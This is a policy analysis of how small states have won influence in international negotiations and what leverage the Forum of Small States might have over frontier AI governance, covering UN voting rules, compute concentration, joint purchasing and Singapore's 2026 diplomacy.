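The Alliance of Small Island States, formed in 1990, is the closest thing to a model for a small-state bloc. Rising seas threaten all its members, and some could disappear, though they are responsible for less than 1 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. They therefore had similar interests and a simple moral case, but Lupel and colleagues note that they differed on many other matters. They agreed on a few core positions and pressed for them through different channels.

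AOSIS also wrote its own texts. In 1994 it submitted a draft protocol that would have required industrial countries to cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 also set binding cuts for industrial countries, but they averaged only about 5 per cent.

In negotiations for the 2015 Paris Agreement, small island states wanted governments to limit warming to 1.5°C, while most large countries had settled on 2°C. The Marshall Islands formed the High Ambition Coalition that year, and it grew to include the European Union and the United States. Lupel and colleagues call the coalition instrumental in getting 1.5°C into the agreement. Governments promised to keep warming "well below" 2°C, but promised only to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Each government sets its own emissions target under the agreement.

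Loss and damage, the harm from climate change that a country can't adapt to, took much longer. In 1991 Vanuatu proposed on behalf of the alliance that industrial countries pay into an insurance pool for low-lying islands. The Paris Agreement has an article on loss and damage, but at American insistence the accompanying decision ruled out using it as a basis for liability or compensation. Governments agreed in 2022 to create a fund and put it into operation a year later. Lupel and colleagues give the Maldives much of the credit and call the fund one of the most significant diplomatic victories for less developed countries in history. The first pledges came to about $700 million, far less than the damage one bad hurricane season can cause.

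The powerful states therefore accepted both demands after removing anything that would have bound them. In 2024, the World Meteorological Organization expected warming to pass 1.5°C at least temporarily within five years. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

AOSIS made up for small delegations partly by meeting often in New York, where its members have missions. Many small states have no missions in the other cities where international organisations are based, according to the Commonwealth Round Table's *Climate change and the active participation of small states in international organisations*. Travel costs are also a problem, and Tuvalu and Kiribati often depend on UN climate funds to attend the negotiations at all, according to DDRN's *Power and Participation in Climate Negotiations*.

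Small states can also make up for their size by using people from outside government. *Participation in negotiation* (Klock and Castro, 2022) examines when smaller and poorer countries add them to their delegations, send more experienced negotiators or keep the same team from one meeting to the next. Small island states have also been able to draw on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. *Alliance of Small Island States* (Baues and Wiese) includes the panel's reports in its study of how the alliance makes up for its lack of power. The UN's new Scientific Panel on AI could help the Forum in a similar way, although AI scientists need companies to give them access, which climate scientists don't need to measure the atmosphere.

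Corbett, Xu and Weller (2019) interviewed more than eighty people to find out how the world's smallest states became a recognised category in several international organisations. They attribute much of this to how competently those states' diplomats presented their vulnerability. Nauru could present itself as vulnerable on AI too, but the Forum as a whole couldn't, since it includes Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates.

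### A ban without the nuclear powers

By the 2010s many countries had given up waiting for the nuclear powers to disarm. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and a few other states led a campaign for a ban on nuclear weapons, with help from the Red Cross and a large coalition of activist groups. The UN General Assembly agreed by majority vote to open negotiations, and Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica presided over them.

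A United Nations conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention, according to the UN's *Conference to Negotiate Legally Binding Instrument Banning Nuclear Weapons Adopts Treaty*. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. Adoption required the votes of only two-thirds of the states present, so the majority could write the ban it wanted without the nuclear powers' agreement.

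No nuclear-armed state attended the negotiations on the nuclear weapons ban treaty, and the Netherlands was the only NATO member that did. Forum members in NATO, such as Norway, Denmark and Estonia, stayed away. The Dutch delegate said the treaty was incompatible with her country's NATO commitments and could not be verified. On the same day, the United States, Britain and France said in a joint statement, also noted by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), that they would never join. Sanders-Zakre (2017) reported in *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted* that the nuclear powers and their allies dismissed the treaty as irrelevant and even potentially dangerous.

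Singapore's delegate said the new treaty should not affect states' rights and obligations under other agreements, such as the NPT, and that negotiators should have done more to avoid legal uncertainty. Switzerland had similar worries but voted in favour.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came into force in 2021, and more than seventy states have joined. Its supporters hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons illegitimate, as earlier treaties did with chemical and biological weapons. It is too early to rule that out, but so far no country has given up a warhead because of the treaty. A frontier AI treaty among countries that build no frontier models would have the same weakness, perhaps to a greater degree. Few countries host nuclear weapons, and an ally of a nuclear power can make a real commitment by refusing to. But nearly every country uses American or Chinese AI and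 would find it hard to stop.

### A place near the G20

Singapore has tried two other methods, organising a group to gain access to a powerful club and chairing a negotiation. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the G20's leaders began to settle economic questions that affected everyone. Singapore formed the Global Governance Group, or 3G, to get small and medium-sized states heard. In *The Global Governance Group*, Chowdhury (2010), a former foreign minister of Bangladesh, saw the G20, and the G8 before it, as economic counterparts to the five countries with vetoes on the Security Council.

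The group sent its views to the UN secretary-general in March 2010 (United Nations, *Letter dated 11 March 2010 from the Permanent Representative of Singapore*, 2010). That June, ahead of a summit in Toronto, its 27 members pressed the G20 not to marginalise smaller countries or undermine the UN (Deen, *Smaller Nations Fear Marginalisation by Elite G20*, 2010). Many members also had financial industries to protect, and the G20 had begun a campaign against tax havens and bank secrecy in April 2009. The Bahamas, Bahrain, Liechtenstein, Monaco and Singapore are all financial centres.

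The 3G gained access to the G20. At Seoul in November 2010, the G20 set a practice of inviting up to five guest countries to its summits. Singapore attended every year from 2010 to 2025 except 2012, usually as the 3G's convenor, according to *Group of Twenty (G20)* by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The 3G now has thirty members and holds a ministerial meeting every September, where it talks to the past, present and next chairs of the G20. It also addressed the G20 foreign ministers directly in a statement when Brazil held their meeting in New York (Global Governance Group, 2024).

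There is much less evidence that the 3G has changed a G20 decision. Its invitations depend on each year's host, and the gap in 2012 suggests that a host can leave Singapore out. Singapore's prime minister also attends in place of a representative chosen by the thirty members. That suits Singapore very well, but it helps Barbados only as far as Singapore chooses to raise Barbados's concerns.

The group has so far spoken about AI only in general terms. At its eighteenth ministerial meeting, the Global Governance Group (2025) called for collaboration so that companies and governments develop and use AI in a "transparent and trustworthy" way. If the G20 takes up frontier AI, as Norway's prime minister wants, small states could work through the 3G, but they would need more specific proposals than this.

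### The cybersecurity talks

Singapore's best recent result came in the UN's working group on the security of information technology, which was open to all UN members and dealt with how states should behave in cyberspace. Singapore's Burhan Gafoor chaired the group from 2021 to 2025, through eleven substantive sessions, according to IISD. Russia had sponsored the resolution that created the group, and the United States and its allies had voted against it. Russia then invaded Ukraine during the group's first year of full work, which made agreement on cyber-attacks look very unlikely.

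The UN's Open-Ended Working Group on ICT security agreed on three annual progress reports and, on 11 July 2025, a final report. UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) highlights two results. One is a directory of officials whom other governments can contact about a cyber incident. More than 115 states were participating by the last session, according to Digital Watch's *Opening of the session*. The other is a permanent "Global Mechanism" at the UN, so governments no longer have to set up a new temporary group every few years.

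The chair of a negotiation has powers that are easy to underrate. According to Lupel and colleagues, these include writing the first draft, talking to every delegation about what it can accept, and deciding which way to steer the talks. When Ireland and Kenya ran the talks on the UN's development goals, they told governments to limit themselves to a few changes and used tight deadlines to extract concessions.

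Gafoor worked in much the same way. Delegations arrived at the last session still disagreeing about how law applies to cyber operations in war, what part companies and activists should play, and how the permanent body should work. On the eve of the decision, Gafoor (2025) wrote to every mission asking for "utmost flexibility" to support his text. He called it a "finely balanced package" that could take surgical changes but not extensive ones, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025). He argued that any large change for one side would lose the other's support.

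The result pleased diplomats more than specialists. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes ringing applause in the room. In *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*, Bean called the agreement a significant breakthrough but said that negotiators had watered down meaningful language on putting the norms into practice. Global Partners Digital was more critical in *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025), asking "Consensus at what cost?" and warning that the compromises made to reach it raised serious concerns for the future.

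Small states gained a contact list and a permanent forum where each has a seat, but no small-state bloc won these. Gafoor had to be acceptable to Moscow, Beijing and Washington, and he would have failed quickly if he had used the chair to press the demands of the Forum of Small States.

The directory could be especially useful for frontier AI. When an AI agent attacks from abroad, the victims' government will treat it as a cyber incident and want a name and phone number in the country the agent came from. The Forum could ask governments to use the existing directory for such incidents. This would not require a new institution or a choice between the Call for Control and WAICO. Participation is voluntary, though, and the directory does not oblige governments to warn each other of an attack.

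The group's history also makes the November 2026 vote on Russia's AI draft look less final. A UN process that begins with a divided vote on a Russian text can still reach consensus if the chair is good and the United States decides to take part.

### What research finds about small delegations

Lupel and colleagues, who worked with Singapore's UN mission, mostly collect successful campaigns, which are easier to remember than failed ones. Research that covers all states gives a less favorable picture.

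In *Who cares about the UN General Assembly*, Vlcek (2023) studied the size of national delegations to the Assembly from 1993 to 2016. He builds on earlier findings, including those of the political scientist Diana Panke, that countries with equal votes differ greatly in how much they take part in negotiations and influence the outcome. Data on 520 international negotiations support this. Powerful states with broad interests spoke most. The states that benefited least from equal speaking rights were small, had no regional group to rely on, and had a weak government apparatus for working out national positions.

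Those data measure speeches, and a country can speak often without changing anything. Interviews with UN diplomats give a better idea of what goes wrong. One committee of the Assembly may hold three to five sets of negotiations at once, more than a small mission can attend. A diplomat from a country with a weak bureaucracy described requesting instructions and getting no answer before the discussion took place. If Forum members had approved a position in advance, each mission would already have its instructions.

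Small states tend to do best when they focus on a few subjects and ignore the rest. AOSIS put most of its effort into climate change, and Aiken raised one nuclear question for four years. Small states also do better where each country has one vote or where decisions must be unanimous. This pattern holds across studies of the EU, UN conferences and the talks on the International Criminal Court, and it fits the cases of AOSIS and Aiken too.

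Small states can make up for their size with experienced diplomats. According to Lehigh University, its researcher Arias finds that small states keep their UN ambassadors much longer than large ones do. German and American diplomats usually move on after two to four years, while Liechtenstein's ambassador has served for more than twenty. She argues that long service brings contacts, knowledge of the issues and mastery of the rules. Gafoor had led Singapore's mission for five years when he became chair of the cyber negotiations and for nine when he finished.

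In 2014 research on small states, a joint project of the International Peace Institute and New Zealand's UN mission, Ó Súilleabháin described a group called ACT that set out to improve the Security Council's working methods and involve countries that are not on it. Its members also included medium-sized and larger states. Opinio Juris' *Small States and the UN Security Council* (2019) argues that small states often disagree on substance but can unite on procedure. In 2022 Liechtenstein got the General Assembly to agree, without a vote, to meet within ten days of any veto in the Council. The permanent members kept their vetoes, but other states can now debate each one in the Assembly.

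The AI demands that Forum members could most easily agree on, such as incident warnings and money to attend the talks, are also largely procedural.

### Which conditions the Forum meets

Its members' shared stake helped AOSIS most. The Forum's members share a stake in early warning, but not in access to chips or limits on who may build frontier AI. A campaign on early warning alone could therefore stay united much as AOSIS did, while a campaign for a complete set of rules on frontier AI would probably split the members as soon as they reached the details.

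The Forum also lacks a draft, and governments negotiate from the text in front of them. Aiken had written a few paragraphs of his own, and AOSIS had proposed a protocol three years before Kyoto. This gap is also the easiest to fill. A few good lawyers could write a page on incident warnings in a few weeks, and the Small States Group, the Forum's offshoot, has already worked out how to write joint texts that members can choose whether to sign.

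Expert staff are scarcer. Switzerland made twenty submissions during the talks on the Nagoya Protocol, an agreement on sharing the benefits of genetic resources, and Lupel and colleagues credit its ideas with helping to prevent deadlock. Very few Forum members could do that on AI. Singapore is the only one that co-founded the network of AI safety institutes in its own right, though Estonia, Finland, Norway and Switzerland have people who could contribute. A small shared team, perhaps with outside researchers on loan, would help a member such as Lesotho more than another speech by its ambassador.

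Consensus is a more awkward condition, because it lets great powers as well as small states block an agreement. It kept the United States, Russia and China in the cyber talks but left the final report weak. The nuclear ban treaty, which needed only a majority to pass, is strong, but no nuclear power has joined it. For early warning, consensus looks like the better choice, since a warning has to come from the country where the incident began, which will usually be the United States or China.

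The Forum cannot control the remaining condition, which is support from major powers. Ireland needed Kennedy, and the islands needed the United States and the European Union at the Paris climate talks. Aiken spent the years before Kennedy took office building a record, so that a text would be ready for a friendly American government. The Forum could do the same under Trump.

Delay is a bigger problem in AI, however. The cyber group took four years, Aiken took three to get his resolution and ten to get his treaty, and the islands waited 31 years for their fund. Leading AI models can change several times in a year, so a text that names particular capabilities could be out of date before a supportive president takes office. A duty to warn would stay relevant for much longer.

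## What leverage would the Forum have over the states that build frontier AI?

The Forum's 108 members make up 56% of the UN's 193 member states, and each country has one vote in the General Assembly. If every country voted, an ordinary resolution would need 97 votes, so a united Forum could pass one on its own. In a speech for the Forum's thirtieth anniversary, Singapore's foreign minister told members that "we now constitute a majority" (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022).

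### How the votes add up

Article 18 of the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority in the Assembly for "important questions." These include recommendations on international peace and security, elections to the Security Council, the admission and expulsion of members, and the budget. Two-thirds of 193 is 129, which would leave the Forum 21 votes short.

Both thresholds are lower in practice, because the article counts only members "present and voting", and the Assembly's rules treat an abstention as not voting. When the Assembly voted on AI in the military domain in December 2024, 161 countries voted for or against, so a two-thirds majority was 108 votes, exactly the size of the Forum. But the Forum could use its numbers only if its members attended, and 27 countries recorded no position that day. Small missions are probably over-represented among the absentees. A country that falls two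 years behind on its UN dues can also lose its vote.

A two-thirds requirement would have stopped Russia's draft on AI governance, which won 79 of the 136 votes cast in committee in November 2026. It would have needed 91, but a simple majority is always enough in committee.

Governments therefore argue about which questions are important, and Article 18 lets a simple majority add new categories to the list. In 1961 the Assembly backed the United States and decided that any change in who held China's seat was an important question, which helped keep Beijing out for ten years. In 1971 the Assembly rejected the same American motion by 59 votes to 55, and Beijing won the seat that night. Opponents of a resolution on frontier AI could likewise argue that it is an important question because it concerns international security. A united Forum could vote that argument down, but its legal case would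 be weak if its own text dwelt on attacks and weapons.

### What a majority can't do

Under the Charter, the Assembly can make recommendations to governments but can bind them only on internal matters such as the UN's budget. A majority could set up an office to collect reports of AI incidents, but no laboratory would have to send any.

A majority can also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. Vanuatu, a Forum member with about 330,000 people, led the campaign that persuaded the Assembly to ask the court in 2023 what duties states have over climate change. In July 2025 the court answered that states must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that failing to do so can make them legally responsible. The Forum could ask whether a state must warn others when it learns that an AI system on its territory threatens them. A good precedent is the Corfu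 Channel case of 1949, in which the court held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. An advisory opinion doesn't bind anyone, and the United States refused to comply even with a binding judgment in 1986. Still, if the court agreed, small states could say that the law already required the warnings they were asking for.

Governments need a treaty to create new duties, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets the default rules for adopting one. Under Article 9, an international conference adopts a text by a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. In smaller negotiations, all the participants must agree. If all 193 UN members voted at a conference, 129 votes would adopt a treaty and 65 would block it. The Forum is therefore better placed to block a text it dislikes than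 to get its own adopted.

Adopting a treaty only settles its wording. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The United States has never ratified the Convention, but it accepts much of it as customary law and would certainly rely on this rule. Negotiators can try to avoid a treaty that excludes the great powers by requiring their ratification before it takes effect. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states, and thirty years later it is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it. Without such a clause, the Forum could end up with a treaty like the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which is in force but has no nuclear-armed members.

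### Where the computing power is

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power. The Paris Peace Forum, which also published the report, gives China 15% and the EU 5%. This leaves about 5% for the rest of the world, including Britain, Japan, India and the Gulf. The report also projected that American companies would spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and China nearly $100 billion. These estimates are a year old and nobody has a full census of AI chips, but the gap is so wide that an error of a few percentage points would matter little.

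The leading developers are just as concentrated. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are Chinese. Among Forum members, the United Arab Emirates has come closest to joining them, with its Falcon models. Donald Trump said at the UN in September 2026 that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there, according to CNews.

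The Forum has 56% of the votes, but two countries outside it have about 90% of the computing power. To influence those countries, members would have to offer or withhold something that the developers or their governments want.

### What members could offer or withhold

Any member can offer legitimacy. On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados, one of the Forum's founders, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. António Guterres said there that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July had never before taken part in a discussion on AI (allAfrica, 2026). Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) counts 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the Assembly's high-level week this year, up from three in 2017.

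China wants these countries' approval more than the United States does, because it presents itself as a partner of the developing world. If Senegal, Laos and Zambia, which all helped to found WAICO, said publicly that a Chinese position was unfair to small countries, they would embarrass China. The United States, which opposes global governance of AI altogether, would mind such criticism less.

Sites and energy for data centres are a more material form of leverage, but few members have much of either. The Emirates has the most, followed by the Nordic countries. Paraguay and Bhutan have surplus hydropower for at least part of the year. Each of these governments has jurisdiction over data centres on its territory, so it could require large ones to report training runs or admit inspectors without a treaty.

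Its bargaining position also improves after construction. Before a company builds, it can go elsewhere, and most of the world's capacity is in the United States. Once the company has spent billions on a building and a power connection, the host can ask for more. Raymond Vernon, an American economist who studied mining and oil companies in the 1960s and 1970s, called this the obsolescing bargain. This effect is weaker for AI than for mines, because the operator can ship the chips out and would want to replace them within a few years. The Emirates also needs American export licences for the chips, so Washington could respond to any pressure by blocking the next delivery.

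Singapore has some control over the chip trade. Nvidia billed about 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore in its 2025 financial year, although it shipped less than 2% of its products there by value. Singapore's courts and customs officers can make it easier or harder to divert chips to buyers whom the United States has barred. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Washington cares a great deal about such diversion, but Singapore could hardly threaten to relax its checks to win concessions for other small states such as Lesotho, because it would lose the trust that makes it a hub.

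The strongest chokepoints are outside the Forum, in the Netherlands, which builds the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips. Two Forum members, Austria and Switzerland, have smaller ones. IMS Nanofabrication, near Vienna, makes the machines that write the patterns for the most advanced chips, and VAT Group in Switzerland makes most of the vacuum valves in chip factories. Both countries could in theory restrict these exports, but that would hurt their own companies, and the American chipmaker Intel owns most of IMS.

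Talent would give the Forum less leverage than it might seem. The Oxford Martin School, summarising the same *Blueprint*, says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China. It suggests that a group of middle-sized "bridge powers" could draw leading researchers home with an inspiring project and enough money. But the 87 include people from other countries who now work in California, and most of them probably come from countries too large for the Forum. Governments also can't order them back. Switzerland might attract some, since several American AI companies have offices in Zurich, but a member without a research university would have little to offer them.

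#### Buying together

Joint purchasing is open to many more members. Wayan Vota, a writer on technology and development, argues for it in *Twenty Finance Ministers Have Leverage. One Does Not* (Vota, 2026). One of his examples is Horizon 1000, for which the Gates Foundation and OpenAI committed $50 million in January 2026 to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. According to Vota, the announcements leave out which country the model will run in, who will keep any version adapted to Rwandan patients, and who will pay after the pilot. He argues that twenty governments negotiating together might be able to insist on answers, which Rwanda can't easily do alone.

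Eastern Caribbean states, most with populations under 200,000, have bought medicines jointly since the 1980s and paid much less than they would have separately. AI would be harder to buy jointly because a hospital in Grenada and a tax office in Laos need different products, though they need the same contract terms. A standard contract could include the demands that members are most likely to agree on, such as incident warnings and notice of model changes.

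Purchasing contracts offer a way around Article 34, because a company that signs one is bound by it even if its government has refused to sign a treaty. Members could therefore get from sellers much of what they would ask of Washington and Beijing. But the rich members, such as Switzerland, Singapore and Norway, account for much of the Forum's spending power and have less reason to pool it. A group of poorer members would be a small customer, though American and Chinese companies compete for new markets, and the group could fall back on freely downloadable models.

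#### Refusing access

Governments can also refuse to let a product into their markets. At Bridgetown, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier laboratory's models in an emergency, and said this had to be a condition of the sale. She also agreed that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. Emmanuel Macron said by video that accepting the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition for market access, allAfrica reported. By then 18 heads of state and government had signed the declaration, up from the six countries reported at its launch two weeks earlier.

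A state's threat to refuse a model works when its market is large enough to matter to the company. Italy's data-protection authority made OpenAI block ChatGPT there at the end of March 2023, and the company restored access within a month, after changing how it informed users about their data. Barbados has about 280,000 people, so a company might leave instead. Refusing a model also doesn't protect a state from attacks from abroad, because people elsewhere can still use the model against it.

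The Forum's strongest market power is inside the EU. Most EU laws need the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the population. The 17 EU countries in the Forum have less than a fifth of the population, so they could not pass a law alone. But if all 17 voted no, a law would fail because only ten governments could support it. Together they could stop the EU from weakening its rules on frontier models, and developers adapt to those rules to sell in Europe. It is unclear whether members such as Hungary and Denmark would vote alike on AI.

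A treaty can apply the same pressure more widely. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 barred its parties from trading ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive, and eventually every country joined. But the United States was one of the treaty's main supporters, and a ban on trade in AI models by the Forum's members alone would not hurt an American or Chinese company very much.

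### Could Washington and Beijing settle it without them?

The United States and China may not need other states to agree on rules for frontier AI. Their laws reach almost every leading developer, two governments can agree faster than 193, and they already have a dialogue on AI. On this view, Forum members would do better to encourage the two to keep talking than to assign their few diplomats to a UN process that neither wants.

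Whether Washington and Beijing would need many other states to join an agreement depends on what the two agree. The usual argument for wide membership is that companies could otherwise move to countries outside the agreement. If the two agreed to test models before release or to warn each other of incidents, each could enforce the rule at home, and few companies would move abroad to avoid a few weeks of testing. If they agreed to slow or stop the training of more powerful models, companies and researchers would have a strong reason to leave and to move chips abroad, and everyone else would have a chance to catch up.

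If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, the tenth of it outside the United States and China would equal the whole world's stock a little over three years earlier. Other countries would need to pool almost all their chips to train a leading model, which is unlikely, so the US and Chinese governments could probably maintain a short pause on their own. A ten-year limit would need other countries to join.

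Even then they would not need all 108 members, because computing power would not move to countries that could not host a serious laboratory, such as Nauru. Among Forum members, only the Emirates, and perhaps Singapore, Switzerland and the Nordic countries, could host one within a few years.

Small states could also matter as places for AI companies to register, as they already do for shipping. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, all Forum members, register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage, though they own few of the ships. Owners register there for low taxes and light rules. An AI company could similarly keep its chips in one country and its legal seat in another that did not scrutinize it. A lasting agreement would have to close such havens, and several of the Forum's smallest members already have the banks and lawyers to become one.

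The great powers could get this cooperation through concessions or coercion. In the 1960s, they offered concessions to get other countries to give up nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised those countries access to peaceful nuclear technology and talks on disarmament, and let its members decide after 25 years whether to extend it.

In October 2025 the United States used economic threats to oppose a planned charge on ships' emissions. Governments at the UN's shipping agency had approved the charge in April, by 63 votes to 16, and were due to adopt it. Washington threatened supporters with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on officials, and delegates voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. An American government that wanted small states to accept limits on AI might well make similar threats, and it could also withhold chips.

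The reply is therefore strongest for a lasting limit on development, which neither government has proposed. For incident warnings and testing, the Forum's leverage is mostly that it can keep asking and put the same terms in its members' contracts.

### A resolution to open talks

In their Call for Control, Finland, Norway and their partners asked UN members to explore an institution for frontier AI. Guterres went further at Bridgetown, urging governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the summit's declaration as a political appeal without firm funding and reports no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

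Suppose that in autumn 2027 Barbados, Finland and Zambia propose a resolution to start formal talks. The resolution would create a committee open to every UN member and give it two years to draft founding rules for the institution that the Call proposes, which would set standards and verify tests.

The closest precedent is tax. In November 2023 the African countries asked the Assembly to open talks on a UN tax convention, against the wishes of most rich countries. The Assembly's Second Committee approved the request by 125 votes to 48, with 9 abstentions (United Nations, *Second Committee Approves Nine Draft Resolutions*). Forum members split, with the Bahamas in favour and Switzerland sceptical of a binding convention, according to a partly AI-written summary on VATupdate (*UN Second Committee Approves Draft Resolutions on International Tax Cooperation*, 2023). A year later 125 countries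 again voted in favour when the committee approved terms for the talks (United Nations, *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions*). This time only 9 voted against and 46 abstained, evidently because many opponents had decided it was better to take part in the talks.

The counts below are guesses based on that vote and the Assembly's earlier votes on AI. The last column shows how many votes the resolution would need if the Assembly treated it as an important question.

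| What happens | Forum members in favour | Others in favour | Total for | Against | Abstaining | Two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors from several regions, with money for poorer delegations | 85 | 50 | 135 | 7 | 30 | 95 |
| Mainly European sponsors, and many developing countries unsure | 55 | 35 | 90 | 20 | 55 | 74 |
| The United States and China both campaign against it | 45 | 25 | 70 | 55 | 40 | 84 |

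The resolution gets a simple majority in every case, and it falls short of two-thirds only if the United States and China both campaign against it. Abstentions do little damage, so the sponsors could accept one from a country like Qatar, which voted for Russia's draft according to Nakanune.ru. They should worry about votes against. The United States would almost certainly vote no. China is harder to predict, since it might support the talks but not want foreign inspectors in its laboratories.

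Suspicion among developing countries could hurt the sponsors more than American opposition. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the Global Digital Compact, told Goldberg that some of these governments had asked whether "safety" was a way to deny them access, like another non-proliferation treaty. She sees more agreement on managing risks now. A promise of shared computing power, like the regional pools of chips that participants proposed at Bridgetown, would help keep these governments' support.

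If the resolution passed, its opponents could still contest its funding. Budget questions need a two-thirds majority under Article 18, and the Assembly's budget committee usually works by consensus, so the United States could delay the funds or bargain over them.

The committee would then choose a chair and a decision rule. If it required consensus, any government could hold up the result. Talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva have worked that way since 2014, and governments recently extended them to 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung. With a two-thirds rule, the majority could finish a text, but the United States might leave. It left the tax talks in February 2025, and they continued without it.

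The committee could propose a UN body or a separate organisation with its own treaty. The Assembly could create a UN body by itself, and that body could publish standards and evaluate any model whose developer agreed. A treaty organisation, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, could send inspectors, but only to countries that joined. With talks starting in 2028, a UN body might be working by 2030 and a treaty organisation some years later.

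If the United States and China did not join, either institution would begin with almost no frontier laboratories to inspect. Members could still agree to buy AI only from developers that had let the institution evaluate their models, which would give companies that wanted those customers a reason to cooperate. But the American government could forbid its companies to give foreign evaluators access on national security grounds. Members would then have to drop the condition or do without American models.

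## Could Singapore lead the Forum into a negotiation?

Any campaign by the Forum would have to start with Singapore, which calls the meetings and supplies the staff. Singapore's leaders said a good deal about frontier AI in 2026, but they spoke for Singapore, not for the Forum's other 107 members.

### What Singapore said and did in 2026

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong signed the Call for Control in September. Three days after its launch Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in the digital ministry, gave the most detailed account so far of what Singapore wants. He told a conference on business with China that countries could regulate AI differently and still agree on a few practical things, according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026):

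- **Evaluation.** Governments need credible tests and should measure the same things, especially when a model can help with advanced cyber-operations or biological research, or can act on its own.
- **Safeguards.** Governments should agree on when extra protection starts, particularly after tests show that a model has crossed an important threshold. Developers might then restrict access, limit the tools a model can reach, log what it does, and make sure an operator can step in.
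- **Incident reporting.** Governments should share information about serious failures and keep talking even when competition is intense.

Tan's proposals go well beyond the Playbook, but he did not suggest who should set the thresholds or what should happen to a company that ignores them.

On 28 October, after an online meeting of the Call's supporters, Wong singled out incident reporting. According to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*, he proposed that interested countries start a pilot programme to test secure ways of sharing information about serious failures and near misses, even when nobody came to harm. He modelled the idea on aviation, where investigators study near misses to prevent crashes.

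Aviation has a second system that matters more to small states. When an aircraft crashes, the country where it came down must promptly notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it. Lessons from near misses can take months, but a port authority under attack needs a warning within hours. Wong's pilot covers the lessons and could be extended to warnings. It would be open to "interested" countries, and those with testing institutes will probably volunteer first, so poorer Forum members could be absent while its rules take shape.

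Foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan came closest to speaking for small states in general. In his speech on 15 October, he said a few powerful states and technology companies must not monopolise the rules. He recalled that the British and Dutch East India companies raised armies and negotiated treaties, though he said he hoped today's companies were different. He warned that a wider digital divide could lead to "a new stage of neo-colonisation", as quoted in CNA's *Small states must have say as world shapes new compact*. He also said that nobody should bear the costs of AI while companies keep the profits, and that countries need research, talent and infrastructure to take part meaningfully.

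A minister from Lesotho or Barbados could have given much of that speech. But Balakrishnan described what Singapore believes as a small state, and neither CNA nor The Straits Times reported that he mentioned the Forum. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, did mention it in parliament in September, but as an example of the many platforms that Singapore uses, The Straits Times reported.

#### Pax Silica and the WAICO invitation

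Singapore has also become more involved in Pax Silica. In the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November, it and nine other governments reaffirmed the importance of cooperating to enforce their policies on protecting sensitive technology, according to the text in Tulsa Today. They also proposed five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks", according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*.

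Singapore does not appear to have publicly answered its invitation to WAICO. It is not among the 37 members listed in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), which SESEC, a European project on Chinese standards, published after the summer's signings. By 3 November there were 38 members, according to *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家, which doesn't name the newest. It is unlikely to be Singapore, because Beijing would have had good reason to announce such a prominent new member. When Wong met China's premier, Li Qiang, in Beijing on 21 November, both talked about closer cooperation on AI, but the account in Taiwan's United Daily News doesn't mention WAICO.

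Analysts see benefits for Singapore in joining WAICO, but also good reasons to hesitate. 商傳媒's *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), a Taiwanese report, quotes the political scientist Chong Ja Ian, who thinks membership would give Singapore more say over AI standards if WAICO turns out to be effective and independent. Miguel Alberto Gomez of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy said it could give Singapore access to technology it can't develop itself and make it less dependent on the United States and its partners. But the same report warns that joining could limit Singapore's dealings with countries that lean towards Washington and bring American technology sanctions.

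According to SESEC, WAICO's council can grant observer status to any state that isn't a member, so Singapore might be able to follow the work on standards without joining. It is unclear whether Washington would accept the distinction between observing and joining.

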